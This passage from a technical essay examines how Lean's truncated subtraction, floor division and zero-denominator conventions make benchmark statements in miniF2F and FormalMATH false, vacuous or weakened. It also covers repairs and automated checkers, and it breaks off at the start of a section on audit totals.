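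The way the language models checked the statements may explain part of this. Each model had to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original problem. `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` translates back to b² - 4b + 5, which matches the original. Because the minus sign looks the same in both, the comparison can't reveal the difference in meaning unless the model also considers the type. A human expert who reads the Lean as ordinary mathematics would miss it for the same reason.

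Both statements are false, not trivial. Two examples can't establish a rate, but truncation probably makes more statements false than easy. Competition problems usually have a definite answer, which the translator writes into the theorem, and when truncation changes the calculation, that answer is usually no longer correct. Truncation can help a prover only if 0 happens to satisfy the conclusion or the bad subtraction is in a hypothesis.

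### Subtraction in miniF2F

Most of the miniF2F statements that the sources print in full avoid truncated subtraction by not subtracting in ℕ. The paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) lists three miniF2F statements that the prover's developers corrected. All three informal problems contain a minus sign, and each translator handled it differently.

In mathd_algebra_247, t = 2s - s² and s = n² - 2^n + 1, and the goal is to find t when n = 3. The translator made s and t real numbers and n an integer. In an inequality about a product, the translator wrote the right side as `(3:ℝ) - 1 / n`, which makes the subtraction real although n is natural. In the third problem, induction_sum_odd, the sum of 2k + 1 for k from 0 to n - 1 is n². The formal statement sums over `Finset.range n`, which contains the numbers below n, so n - 1 does not appear.

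That last choice matters because the statement has no hypothesis that n is positive. A literal translation would sum over `Finset.Icc 0 (n - 1)`. At n = 0, `n - 1` truncates to 0, so the range contains only 0 and the sum is 1, but n² is 0. With `Finset.range n`, the sum at n = 0 is empty and both sides are 0.

DeepSeek corrected other kinds of errors. The original mathd_algebra_247 declared n twice, so n = 3 did not apply to the n in the formula for s. The original induction_sum_odd lacked brackets, so it added 1 once at the end instead of once per term. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), a manual audit of the whole benchmark, found 16 unprovable statements. Its examples of the causes include missing brackets and wrong library functions, but not truncation. Some subtractions in miniF2F may still truncate, since the checker from Ammanamanchi and colleagues reports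 subtractions without a provable guard in every version they examined.

The same problems show how much easier a statement could become to prove if the translator chose ℕ. Suppose s and t in mathd_algebra_247 were natural numbers. The conclusion t = 0 would then mean only that 2s ≤ s², which holds for every natural number except 1. A prover would no longer need to know that s is exactly 2, because incorrect values such as 3 or 50 would also give t = 0.

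The effect is much larger in problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad. It takes a triangle with sides a, b and c and asks for a proof that

a²b(a - b) + b²c(b - c) + c²a(c - a) ≥ 0,

and for the cases of equality. The miniF2F versions that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print use real numbers, which preserves the difficulty. If a, b and c were natural numbers, the inequality would be trivially true, and the prover could ignore the triangle.

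Asking for the equality case as well, as Harmonic's version does, would barely help. A sum of natural numbers is 0 only when every term is 0. With positive sides, the first term is 0 exactly when a ≤ b, the second when b ≤ c and the third when c ≤ a. Together these inequalities give a = b = c, which is the correct answer to the original question. The olympiad problem would then have a routine proof of a few lines, though its formal statement would differ from the faithful one only in the type of three variables.

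### Repairing a subtraction

The repairs differ in how much of the statement they change, and not every repair suits every problem.

Rewriting the subtraction as an addition keeps everything in ℕ. In FormalMATH 5164, `x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5` becomes `x + 4 * b = b^2 + 5`. This has the right solutions for every b, including b = 1, 2 and 3, and the prover has no casts to handle. However, the formal statement looks less like the informal problem, so a reviewer has to do a line of algebra to compare them. Changing the order to `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` also works here, because b² + 5 is always larger than 4b. A checker that relies on linear arithmetic would probably still flag it, since that inequality involves a square.

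**Casting before subtracting** stays closer to the original text. In problem 5164, writing `(x : ℤ) = b^2 - 4 * b + 5` is enough. The divisibility condition in olymid_ref_base_3054 has no equally simple form as an addition, so the obvious repair is `(7 ^ k - 3 ^ n : ℤ) ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2`. The exponents remain natural numbers, and -32 divides 32 as it should.

The target type of the cast has to contain negative numbers. Subtraction on Mathlib's non-negative reals truncates just as it does on ℕ, so casting to that type does not prevent truncation.

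**Declaring the variables in ℤ** from the start produces the cleanest text, and proofs can use the ordinary laws of algebra without conditions. But the translator has to state every restriction that ℕ would have implied. In problem 5164, if a is an integer and the translator forgets 0 < a, then a = 0 puts 1 into M, the two sets become equal, and the strict inclusion is false again. In olymid_ref_base_3054, k and n cannot be integers because they are exponents, and Lean does not define an integer raised to an integer power.

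These repairs all restore the difficulty of the informal problem. Problem 5164 goes from impossible to a short exercise, in which the prover takes b = a + 2 to show that M lies inside N, then observes that 1 is in N but not in M. The divisibility problem goes from impossible to olympiad level. The constructed versions of the 1983 problem would go from trivial to hard. Casting a subtraction that was already safe doesn't change what the theorem means, only which tools work smoothly in the proof.

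**Adding a guard** is the obvious repair, but also the riskiest. It works when the informal problem already implies the condition, for example when a problem about positive integers uses n - 1 and the translator forgot to write 0 < n. But a guard is wrong when the problem includes negative values, as both FormalMATH examples do. Requiring 4b ≤ b² in the definition of N excludes b = 1, 2 and 3, so N still lacks 1 and 2, and the theorem is still false.

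Adding the guard 3^n ≤ 7^k to olymid_ref_base_3054 has a worse effect, because it excludes k = 2, n = 4, which is the problem's only solution and the one case where the theorem failed. Both sides of the equivalence are false in every remaining case, so the theorem becomes true. The checker would find the guard among the hypotheses and stop reporting the subtraction. A prover could then earn credit for solving the problem without considering its solution.

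## Checking division on natural numbers and integers

When Lean carries out a division in ℕ or ℤ, the reader has to check which kind of division the informal problem calls for. Floor division is right if the intended result is how many times one number fits into another, ignoring the remainder. If the intended result is a fraction, Lean's value is wrong unless the division is exact. Fractions made only of numerals, such as 1/2 or 1/4, are worth checking first, especially in exponents.

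### Rounding inside a formula

The size of the rounding error depends on where the division occurs in the expression. Suppose a translator computes the area of a triangle with base 3 and height 5 in ℕ. Lean evaluates `1 / 2 * 3 * 5` from left to right, so 1 / 2 becomes 0 and the result is 0. Writing `3 * 5 / 2` instead gives 7, which is closer to the true area of 7.5. Similarly, 20 per cent of 50 comes out as 0 from `20 / 100 * 50` and as 10 from `20 * 50 / 100`. Dividing last reduces the error, and eliminates it if the division is exact.

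Rounding also affects some comparisons and not others. A theorem in LeanSearch states that, for positive k, x ≤ y / k holds exactly when x * k ≤ y. Exact division obeys the same rule, so rounding doesn't affect this comparison. The other rows of this table, where a, b and c are natural numbers and b is positive, follow from that theorem.

| Expression in ℕ | What it amounts to | Same as exact division? |
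|---|---|---|
| c ≤ a / b | bc ≤ a | yes |
| a / b < c | a < bc | yes |
| c < a / b | b(c + 1) ≤ a | no, ordinarily bc < a |
| a / b ≤ c | a < b(c + 1) | no, ordinarily a ≤ bc |
| a / b = c | bc ≤ a < b(c + 1) | no, ordinarily a = bc |

A theorem that assumes `n / 2 = 3` and concludes n = 6 is false, because n could also be 7. If the equation is the conclusion instead, it is weaker than the translator intended, since the prover only has to show that n is 6 or 7. The table also holds on ℤ when b is positive.

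### A vacuous statement: mathd_algebra_275

This miniF2F problem gives (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for (⁴√11)^(6x+2). There is no need to find x. Write r for ⁴√11, so that r⁴ = 11 and r⁸ = 121. The second exponent is twice the first plus 8, since 2(3x − 3) + 8 = 6x + 2. Therefore

r^(6x+2) = (r^(3x−3))² · r⁸ = (1/5)² · 121 = 121/25.

The faulty formal statement looks like a direct copy of the problem:

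```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  sorry
```

The statement contains three different fractions, and only 1/4 has the wrong value in Lean. The fractions 1/5 and 121/25 are each equated with a real number, so Lean treats them as real. Nothing sets the type of 1/4, so Lean divides in ℕ and gets 0. The base is then 11⁰ = 1, and every real power of 1 is 1. The hypothesis `h` therefore reduces to 1 = 1/5, which no x satisfies, so the statement is vacuous.

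The conclusion is also false, since it means that 1 = 121/25. The informal solution no longer leads to the stated answer. Its algebra still reduces the goal to (1/5)² · r⁸, but r⁸ is now 1, so the result is 1/25. Any successful proof has to use the contradiction in `h`. The command `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numerical expressions in the hypothesis, finds it in one step.

Writing the exponent as `(1 / 4 : ℝ)` in both the hypothesis and the conclusion repairs the theorem. If only the hypothesis is corrected, some real x satisfies it, but the conclusion still reduces to 1 = 121/25, so the theorem is false. Correcting only the conclusion leaves the theorem vacuous.

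### Which versions had the error

Thomas Zhu reported the error on 1 May 2025 in a forum thread about another benchmark. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, had asked about the quality of DeepSeek's new problem set, and Zhu replied with an example from miniF2F's test set, mathd_algebra_275. Zhu had noticed that the Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 teams had both missed the problem's faulty exponent, and that DeepSeek's prover had proved the statement.

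Kimina's team used a copy of miniF2F published by Numina. Team member Mert Ünsal thought this copy already included all of Harmonic's corrections, but the text he posted still had the bare `1 / 4`. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that the exponent was zero and that Harmonic's version was correct. Zhu submitted a correction to Numina's copy, and Ünsal accepted it about four hours after Zhu's first message. The hosting site's comparison view didn't show the change because of how the site stores large files, so a researcher has to load the dataset from before and after the correction and compare the two.

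According to Zhu in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, DeepSeek started from Numina's copy and revised three statements. mathd_algebra_275 was not one of them, so the prover's published result on that problem is for the vacuous version.

The correct text was therefore available before either team needed it. Rute explained that researchers avoided Harmonic's version because it had moved problems between the training and test sets. This problem, for example, belongs to the original test set, but the link Rute posted leads to Harmonic's training file.

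The history of other versions is less clear. The thread gives no date for a correction in the widely used Lean 4 port that Kaiyu Yang maintains. *MiniF2F*, Google DeepMind's description of its own version, doesn't mention this problem. The maintainers removed known false statements, but that wouldn't have caught this one, because a vacuous statement is true. They also strengthened some statements, and this may be one of them.

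The line may once have been correct, because the exponent would have been a quarter in Lean 4 before the late 2023 change to how it handles powers. Rute attributes some of miniF2F's errors to the Lean 3 original and others to the move to Lean 4, but doesn't say which explanation applies here.

### Cube roots of negative numbers

A formal statement can be false even when its fractional exponents have the right type. Another miniF2F problem assumes that r is real and that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The formal statement correctly writes the exponent as `(1/3 : ℝ)`, but Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal counterexample to the statement.

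Negative values of r cause the trouble. In school mathematics the cube root of −8 is −2, so a negative r makes the left side of the hypothesis negative, and it can't equal 3. Mathlib's power function is defined to fit the theory of complex numbers. For a negative base and exponent 1/3, it multiplies the cube root of the absolute value by cos(π/3), which is ½, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 in Lean. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the hypothesis, but r³ + 1/r³ is then negative and can't be 5778.

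Ospanov and colleagues give three repairs. The simplest adds the guard 0 ≤ r, which excludes no value of r that the school reading allows. Another adds a less readable condition, r^(1/3) ≠ ½(−r)^(1/3), which in Mathlib holds exactly when r is positive. The repair they chose for miniF2F-v2, their corrected edition, defines a new power function that, for negative x, takes the root of −x and changes the sign. Its exponent is rational, so a plain `1/3` means one third in Lean. The function would make (−2)² equal to −4, so it doesn't work for powers in general, but it agrees with school mathematics for odd roots, and the problem uses it only for cube roots.

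The fourth root in mathd_algebra_275 doesn't have this difficulty because its base, 11, is positive.

### A false statement: omni_theorem_2926

Rounding a constant fraction to 0 can also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues include such a case among the examples they give to language models that check translations. The informal problem asks for the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9. Since 4/9 is less than a half and 5/9 is more, the answer is 5. The formal statement is:

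```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 :
    IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5 := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast` means that 5 belongs to the set and that no member of the set is smaller. Nothing in the statement specifies a type, so Lean uses ℕ throughout. In ℕ, 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 for every n up to 8. The smallest n that satisfies 0 < n/9 is therefore 9, and the theorem is false. Substituting 5 is enough to refute it, because 5/9 is 0 and 0 is not less than 0.

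Both divisions have to change. If the translator corrects only one, the least natural number in the set is still wrong:

| 1/2 computed in | n/9 computed in | Condition on n | Least n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℕ | ℕ | 9 fits into n at least once | 9 |
| ℚ | ℕ | 9 fits into n at least once | 9 |
| ℕ | ℚ | n is positive | 1 |
| ℚ | ℚ | n is more than 4.5 | 5 |

The translator has to keep n an integer and either make the division exact, as in `{n : ℤ | (1 / 2 : ℚ) < n / 9}`, or clear the fractions, as in `{n : ℤ | 9 < 2 * n}`, which leaves no division to check. Changing only the type of n does not correct the theorem. On ℤ the answer is still 9, since integer division also rounds these quotients down. If n is real, the set contains every number above 4.5 and has no least member, so the theorem is false for a different reason.

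In mathd_algebra_275, rounding the fraction made a hypothesis impossible, so a prover could get credit for a one-line proof. The statement here has no hypotheses, so rounding changes the correct answer and every prover fails.

### A prover's own lemma with the exponent 1/m

Provers often state lemmas on the way to a proof, and they can make the same mistake in these lemmas as the translator. The miniF2F problem algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn is to prove that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. A standard solution uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of m non-negative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product.

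The forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* contains part of that prover's attempt. The attempt states the inequality as a lemma: for every sequence x of non-negative reals and every m, the sum of the first m terms divided by m is at least their product raised to the power `(1 / m)`.

The forum's archive has dropped some symbols, including ≥ and the declared type of m. But m must be a natural number, because the lemma takes its sum and product over `Finset.range m`, and `Finset.range` accepts only natural numbers. The division in the exponent is therefore floor division, so 1 / m is 1 when m = 1 and 0 for every larger m.

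For two or more numbers, then, the right side is always 1, so the lemma states that their average is at least 1. This is false when there are two numbers and both are ½. The lemma also fails at m = 0, because the average of no numbers is 0 / 0, which Lean sets to 0, while the right side is 1. To be the usual inequality, the lemma would need the exponent `(1 / m : ℝ)` and the hypothesis 0 < m.

In the problem itself, the product is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so the lemma would have given the needed result despite the wrong exponent. But the prover stated the lemma for all sequences, and that general version can't be proved. The attempt seemed to succeed only because a bug in Lean 4.9 hid that the proof was unfinished. The forum discussion focuses on that bug and doesn't mention the exponent.

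### When floor division is intended

Many competition problems call for floor division, and a translator who removed it would introduce an error. The tens digit of 374 is `374 / 10 % 10`, where `%` gives the remainder. Here 374 / 10 is 37, which leaves remainder 7 when divided by 10. The number of multiples of 7 from 1 to 100 is 100 / 7, which is 14. The number of zeros at the end of 30! is 30 / 5 + 30 / 25, or 6 + 1, because each multiple of 5 contributes one factor of 5 and 25 contributes a second. With real division these expressions would give fractions, which cannot be digits or counts.

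Floor division is also harmless when there is no remainder to discard. For example, the formula `n * (n + 1) / 2` for the sum of the first n positive integers is safe on ℕ because either n or n + 1 is even. Rearranging it as `n / 2 * (n + 1)` breaks it for odd n, giving 4 instead of 6 at n = 3. In general, the guards for a quotient a / b that should be exact are b ∣ a and b ≠ 0.

Problems about divisibility need more care, because the sign for "divides" is `∣`, not `/`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list x / y as a mistranslation of "x divides y". It also puts the numbers in the wrong order. For example, 3 divides 12, but 3 / 12 is 0. The phrase "n/7 is an integer" is also easy to mistranslate. On ℕ every quotient is a whole number, so the statement that some natural number k satisfies `n / 7 = k` is true for every n. It is trivial to prove as a conclusion, and it doesn't restrict n as a hypothesis.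 The faithful translation is `7 ∣ n`, which Lean defines to mean that n = 7 * c for some c.

A program can find these divisions more easily than it can judge whether they are correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' integer-division checker looks at the numerals in an expression such as 1/4. They describe its warnings as informational because some of the divisions are correct, so a reader still has to compare each flagged division with the informal problem. The competition edition of miniF2F-v2, whose statements Ospanov and colleagues checked by hand, produces more of these warnings than Kaiyu Yang's port does.

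### Disabling division on ℕ and ℤ

In Rute's thread, Zhu suggested a stricter approach for statements written by a language model, which was to turn off Lean's `autoImplicit` setting, which silently declares any variable the author forgot to declare. Zhu added that disabling division on ℕ and ℤ would probably prevent many errors too. Nobody in the thread took up the suggestion about division, and Zhu didn't test it.

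The change would be technically small. Lean finds the function for the `/` sign through a registered definition called an instance, and each number type has its own. The instance for ℕ is a single line in the library. If a file disables the instances for ℕ and ℤ, Lean has no function for `1 / 4` on those types and should report an error where it now returns 0. Both mathd_algebra_275 and omni_theorem_2926 would have failed to compile. Remainders and divisibility have separate instances, so `%` and `∣` would keep working.

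Legitimate uses of floor division become more awkward. A translator could still use the operation's full name and write the tens digit of n as `Nat.div n 10 % 10`. This makes the intention explicit, but the statement looks less like the informal problem. The library's theorems about division also use the `/` sign, so a prover would often have to convert one form to the other before applying them. A separate sign for floor division that produces the same underlying expression as `/` would avoid the conversion, though the group preparing the benchmark would have to define it.

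An error message also doesn't guarantee a good repair. A language model given the error for omni_theorem_2926 might declare n real, and the new version would compile but still be false. Or it might replace every `/` with `Nat.div`, which would restore the original fault. The restriction also wouldn't affect divisions in ℚ or ℝ, including the one in the cube root problem, whose exponent already had the right type.

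Turning off `autoImplicit` takes very little work by comparison, since the author only has to declare each variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it for all benchmarks, but for arithmetic they recommend running checkers and don't propose disabling any operation. Zhu's restriction makes most sense while an AI system is drafting new statements in bulk. At that stage a false alarm leads to one rewrite, while a vacuous statement that gets through can stay in a benchmark for years.

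## Checking denominators and inverses that can be zero

The equation 1/x = x has two real solutions, 1 and -1. A translator might state this as follows:

```
theorem self_reciprocal (x : ℝ) (h : 1 / x = x) :
    x = 1 ∨ x = -1 := by
  sorry
```

In Lean this theorem is false. Because 0⁻¹ = 0, the value x = 0 satisfies the hypothesis, and it isn't 1 or -1. Adding the guard `x ≠ 0` makes the theorem true. Declaring x real rules out floor division, but a / 0 is 0 on all four number types. (Earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero, according to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025), but this caused difficulties when rewriting expressions.)

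For every type, the check is to find the values of the variables that make each denominator or inverse zero, put 0 in place of the quotient, and work out whether the hypotheses and the conclusion hold there. If the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails, the theorem is false. If a hypothesis fails, the theorem holds at that point, though its proof may have to handle that case.

The comparison applied to a quotient often determines whether a hypothesis excludes a zero denominator. When b = 0, the equation a / b = 5 is false, and so is a / b > 0, so either of these as a hypothesis implies b ≠ 0. But a / b = 0, a / b ≥ 0 and a / b < 5 are all true at b = 0, so a hypothesis of this form does not exclude that case.

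Some denominators don't appear in the text. In Mathlib, the tangent equals sine over cosine, so the tangent of 90 degrees is 0. The logarithm of x to base b is log x / log b, so every logarithm to base 1 is 0. Negative powers of 0 are also 0.

### Three extra cases in amc12b_2021_p3

This miniF2F problem, from the American Mathematics Competitions, gives a nested fraction and asks for x:

```
theorem amc12b_2021_p3 (x : ℝ)
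    (h₀ : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144 / 53) :
    x = 3 / 4 := by
  sorry
```

Three values of x make a denominator zero. At x = -3 the innermost quotient is 2 / 0, which Lean sets to 0. The denominator around it is then 2, the next one is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the whole left side is 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. The other two values work the same way:

| x | Denominator that is zero | Left side in Lean |
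|---|---|---|
| -3 | 3 + x | 8/3 |
| -4 | 2 + 2 / (3 + x) | 3 |
| -11/3 | 1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x)) | 2 |

None of these is 144/53, so the hypothesis fails at all three values and the theorem is true.

Proving it is more awkward than the school solution suggests. In Rute's thread about ProverBench, Deming Xu reported failing to get DeepSeek's model to prove it. Lean's usual tool for clearing denominators, `field_simp`, requires them to be nonzero, and the statement includes no such hypothesis. Xu eventually found a proof by cases on whether each denominator is zero. Xu also thought that restricted domains, including those of square roots and tangents, make many miniF2F proofs longer than they are on paper.

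In this problem a prover can avoid the cases by undoing the operations from the outside in. Subtracting 2 leaves 1 / A = 38/53, where A is the outermost denominator. In Lean, taking the reciprocal twice returns the original number, even if it is 0, so A = 53/38 follows with no condition on A. Repeating the step gives 38/15 for the next denominator and 15/4 for 3 + x, so x = 3/4.

The same argument works with any real number in place of 144/53. Each operation can be undone in Lean, so exactly one x satisfies the equation. In ordinary arithmetic the equation has no solution when the right side is 8/3, 3 or 2, which are the values Lean assigns to the fraction at the three excluded points. A problem that asked for a proof that the fraction never equals 3 would therefore be correct on paper but false in Lean, where x = -4 is a counterexample.

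### Removing three assumptions from aime_1990_p4

The unknown in this problem appears in three separate fractions, so a prover can't undo the operations one at a time. The problem comes from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and its original miniF2F statement was:

```
theorem aime_1990_p4 (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 < x)
    (h₁ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 29 ≠ 0)
    (h₂ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 45 ≠ 0)
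    (h₃ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 69 ≠ 0)
    (h₄ : 1 / (x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 29) + 1 / (x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 45)
        - 2 / (x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 69) = 0) :
    x = 13 := by
  sorry
```

Substituting y = x² - 10x - 29 turns the equation into 1/y + 1/(y - 16) - 2/(y - 40) = 0. Clearing the denominators gives 640 - 64y = 0, so y = 10. Then x² - 10x - 39 = 0, which factors as (x - 13)(x + 3) = 0, so the positive solution is 13.

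Ospanov and colleagues deleted `h₁`, `h₂` and `h₃` in miniF2F-v2. They argue that the contestants' text did not contain these assumptions and that the theorem doesn't need them. They are right that the theorem doesn't need them. In Lean the left side of the equation is -1/80 when y = 0, 7/48 when y = 16, and 1/15 when y = 40. None of these values is 0, so `h₄` already rules out all three cases.

The two versions therefore cover the same values of x. The only difference is that in the new one, the prover has to derive the three assumptions before multiplying out. Each derivation is short. For example, if y = 0, the other denominators are -16 and -40, and the rest is arithmetic with fractions that doesn't require finding x. Ospanov and colleagues class the original as a simplified problem, but they don't give a separate score for problems where they removed only this kind of assumption.

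The deletion probably also adds warnings from the division checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built. The original statement gives the guards explicitly, but in the new one they follow only from an equation between fractions, which the checker's simple methods can't handle. One version of a benchmark can therefore produce more warnings than another without containing more errors.

### Whether to state the domain conditions

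Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, recommends the opposite in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. If a hypothesis contains a division, Myers adds a hypothesis that the divisor is not zero. If the conclusion contains one, the solver must also prove that the divisor is not zero. Under this convention, aime_1990_p4 keeps its three assumptions, and amc12b_2021_p3 gains three, which let `field_simp` clear the fractions.

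The rule for conclusions exposes a different fault, a hypothesis that is too weak. Suppose a problem assumes b ≥ c and asks for a proof that 1/(b - c) ≥ 0. Lean accepts this even for b = c, where the informal claim has no meaning. Under Myers's convention the goal becomes `b - c ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / (b - c) ≥ 0`, which cannot be proved from b ≥ c alone, so the problem should have assumed b > c. When the conclusion equates a quotient with a non-zero number, the added requirement adds almost no work to the proof, because in Lean the quotient would be zero if its divisor were zero.

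Myers allows a translator to omit the condition when the divisor is obviously non-zero, as with x² + 1 for real x. Myers also accepts a junk value inside a larger expression if the whole expression clearly still has the right value, as n * (n - 1) / 2 does at n = 0.

The disagreement is about what the informal equation already implies. Myers holds that a division in a hypothesis implies that the divisor is not zero, and that a formal statement should not require anyone to prove things about junk values, which are not part of the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues compare the formal statement with the wording of the examination paper, which doesn't include the three conditions. They have a point that if the conditions are written out, the prover doesn't have to notice them.

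For aime_1990_p4, Myers's position seems stronger. A contestant could multiply out the denominators, find 13, and check that the denominators are then 10, -6 and -30, without having to consider what the equation would mean if 1/0 were 0. The revised statement requires that work and three arguments needed only because of Lean's convention, so it is slightly harder than the competition problem. If the statement assumes that the denominators are nonzero, the proof follows the contestant's.

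Deleting the conditions also requires more care than adding them. Deleting them was safe here because none of the three junk values satisfied the equation. Deleting x ≠ 0 from the theorem about 1/x = x would make that theorem false. Ospanov and colleagues are protected against this error because they wrote a formal proof of every statement in miniF2F-v2, and a false statement has no proof. A translator who follows their practice without writing the proofs has to do the zero check by hand.

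Even miniF2F-v2 does not apply one rule throughout. Problem 2 of the 1960 Olympiad asks for which real x

4x² / (1 - √(1 + 2x))² < 2x + 9.

In the simplified edition, Ospanov and colleagues' informal statement includes the conditions that 1 + 2x ≥ 0 and that the denominator is not zero. Its conclusion is that -1/2 ≤ x < 45/8.

The condition on the square root is essential because Mathlib sets the square root of a negative number to 0. At x = -1 the inequality therefore becomes 4 < 7, which is true, although -1 is outside the stated range. The condition on the denominator could be removed, since it excludes only x = 0. At that point Lean evaluates the left side as 0 / 0 = 0, so the inequality becomes 0 < 9, which is true, and 0 is inside the stated range.

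That condition matters again if the translator asks for the exact set of solutions, as the Olympiad did. The full answer excludes 0 because the fraction is undefined there. Without the condition, a theorem saying that the inequality holds exactly when -1/2 ≤ x < 45/8 and x ≠ 0 would be false, since in Lean the inequality also holds at 0. When OpenAI's o4-mini translated the original version of the problem, it included both domain conditions and x ≠ 0 in the answer, although the informal text stated none of them.

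### Guards inside a "for all" hypothesis

In the problems so far, x is one fixed number, and a guard on it leaves the prover with fewer cases. When a hypothesis begins with "for all x", a guard on x can make the proof harder, because the hypothesis then applies to fewer values of x and gives the prover less to work with.

As a constructed example, let f be a function with f(x) + 2f(1/x) = 3x for every non-zero real x. Replacing x by 1/x gives a second equation, and solving the two gives f(x) = 2/x - x. Suppose the translator declares f on all of ℝ and omits the condition x ≠ 0. At x = 0 the hypothesis becomes 3f(0) = 0, so f(0) = 0. The formula also gives 2/0 - 0 = 0, so the theorem is still true, but only by luck.

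Suppose the translator notices the omission and adds x ≠ 0 to the hypothesis but not to the conclusion. The theorem is then false. The hypothesis no longer determines f(0), so it could be 7, but the conclusion still requires f(0) = 0. The condition has to go in both places, or f needs a domain without 0. Myers prefers a restricted domain for functions of this kind, so that the formal statement includes only values of f that exist in the informal problem.

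A FormalMATH statement, algebra_56552, has a similar gap at zero. The informal problem gives a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2^n, and asks for a proof that n divides a_n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the formal statement fails to exclude n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so the sum at n = 0 is 0, while 2^0 is 1. The hypothesis therefore includes the claim 0 = 1, which makes the statement vacuous.

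Guarding only the hypothesis would again make the theorem false. At n = 0 the conclusion is that 0 divides a_0, which means a_0 = 0, and the guarded hypothesis doesn't imply that. The junk value here is an empty set of divisors, which is similar to 0⁻¹ = 0 but involves no division.

### Searching for a benchmark statement that 0⁻¹ = 0 broke

None of the sources examined here documents a miniF2F statement made false or trivial by the convention 0⁻¹ = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that an unguarded denominator can make a goal trivial or a false claim provable, but their worked examples include no such case from miniF2F. Google DeepMind's description of its own version, *MiniF2F*, doesn't mention one either. The cube-root problem from the same benchmark contains a reciprocal, but its counterexamples are negative numbers. Zero is not a counterexample because at r = 0 the hypothesis becomes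 0 = 3, which is false. There is at least one report of a problem with truncated subtraction. Myers recalls an attempted AI solution to problem 6 of the 2001 Olympiad that ran into a miniF2F statement with the wrong kind of subtraction.

The difference is mathematically plausible. Truncation changes a - b whenever a is less than b, which can be a large part of a problem's range. In a one-variable equation over the reals, a denominator is usually zero at only a few points, and the junk values there matter only if they happen to satisfy the equation. In amc12b_2021_p3 and aime_1990_p4 they don't. They are more likely to do so where 0 has a special role, as in 1/x = x, or in inequalities, which a junk value of 0 can easily satisfy. The absence of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for weakened statements, because a successful proof doesn't reveal the weakening.

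Outside miniF2F, volunteers are translating Paul Erdős's hundreds of mathematical problems into Lean. The formal statement of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. According to Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025), Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a counterexample that used this mistake, which also interacted with Mathlib's junk values. The mathematician John Carlos Baez instead describes the result as a trivial proof.

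One account implies that the formal statement was false, and the other that it was weakened. Alexeev, who worked on these problems with Aristotle, gives the more detailed account but doesn't print the faulty statement. A guard on the wrong variable can produce either fault. Suppose a theorem says that any sequence u of numbers between 0 and 1 has indices m and n with |u(m + n) - u(m)| ≤ 1/(2n), but requires only m ≠ 0. The theorem is weakened because a prover can choose n = 0, which reduces the inequality to 0 ≤ 0. If a theorem instead claims that m < m + 1/n in the reals for all natural numbers m and n with m ≠ 0, then n = 0 gives m < m, so the theorem is false.

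## Counting affected statements and measuring the effect on scores

Individual statements show how Lean's arithmetic can change a theorem, but not how often it does. The widest count comes from an audit that Ammanamanchi and colleagues published in June 2026. They ran automated checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a machine-checkable certificate. Neither figure is the number of statements spoiled by truncation, rounding or a zero denominator, and nobody has published that number for miniF2F or any of the other benchmarks.

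### How a checker reaches a finding

The 12 checkers are Lean programs that examine each statement after elaboration. When the subtraction checker finds a - b in ℕ, it uses three Lean tactics to try to prove the guard b ≤ a from the statement's hypotheses. `assumption` looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies expressions with library lemmas, and `omega` does linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The checker reports the expression, its location and a suggested fix only if all three fail.

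The zero-division checker works the same way with the guard b ≠ 0, so a hypothesis such as 0 < b satisfies it. Another checker covers functions such as the square root and the logarithm, which return junk values outside their usual domains.

Two more checkers look for proof that a statement is defective. One tests small values, such as the integers from -10 to 10, for a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. The other tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would show that the statement is vacuous.

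The statement u_math_684, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues use as an example in their prompts for language models, shows how a warning differs from a certificate. It defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for a natural number t from 1 to 6 and claims that P = 160 exactly when t = 2. The subtraction's guard, 12t ≤ t², is false for every permitted t, so no tactic can prove it and the checker should issue a warning. Trying small values then shows that the theorem is false, because at t = 2 the subtraction truncates to 0 and P is 180, not 160.

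A warning means only that the tactics didn't prove a guard. Sometimes the guard holds but is too hard for them to prove, as with the nested fractions in amc12b_2021_p3. In other cases the guard fails without affecting the theorem, as with n * (n - 1) / 2 at n = 0.

Certificates are reliable, but a statement without one can still be false or vacuous. The search for counterexamples covers only small values and claims that Lean can decide by computation, which leaves out most claims about real numbers. The vacuity checker relies on `omega` and `simp`, so it misses contradictions that need more reasoning.

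### What the totals contain

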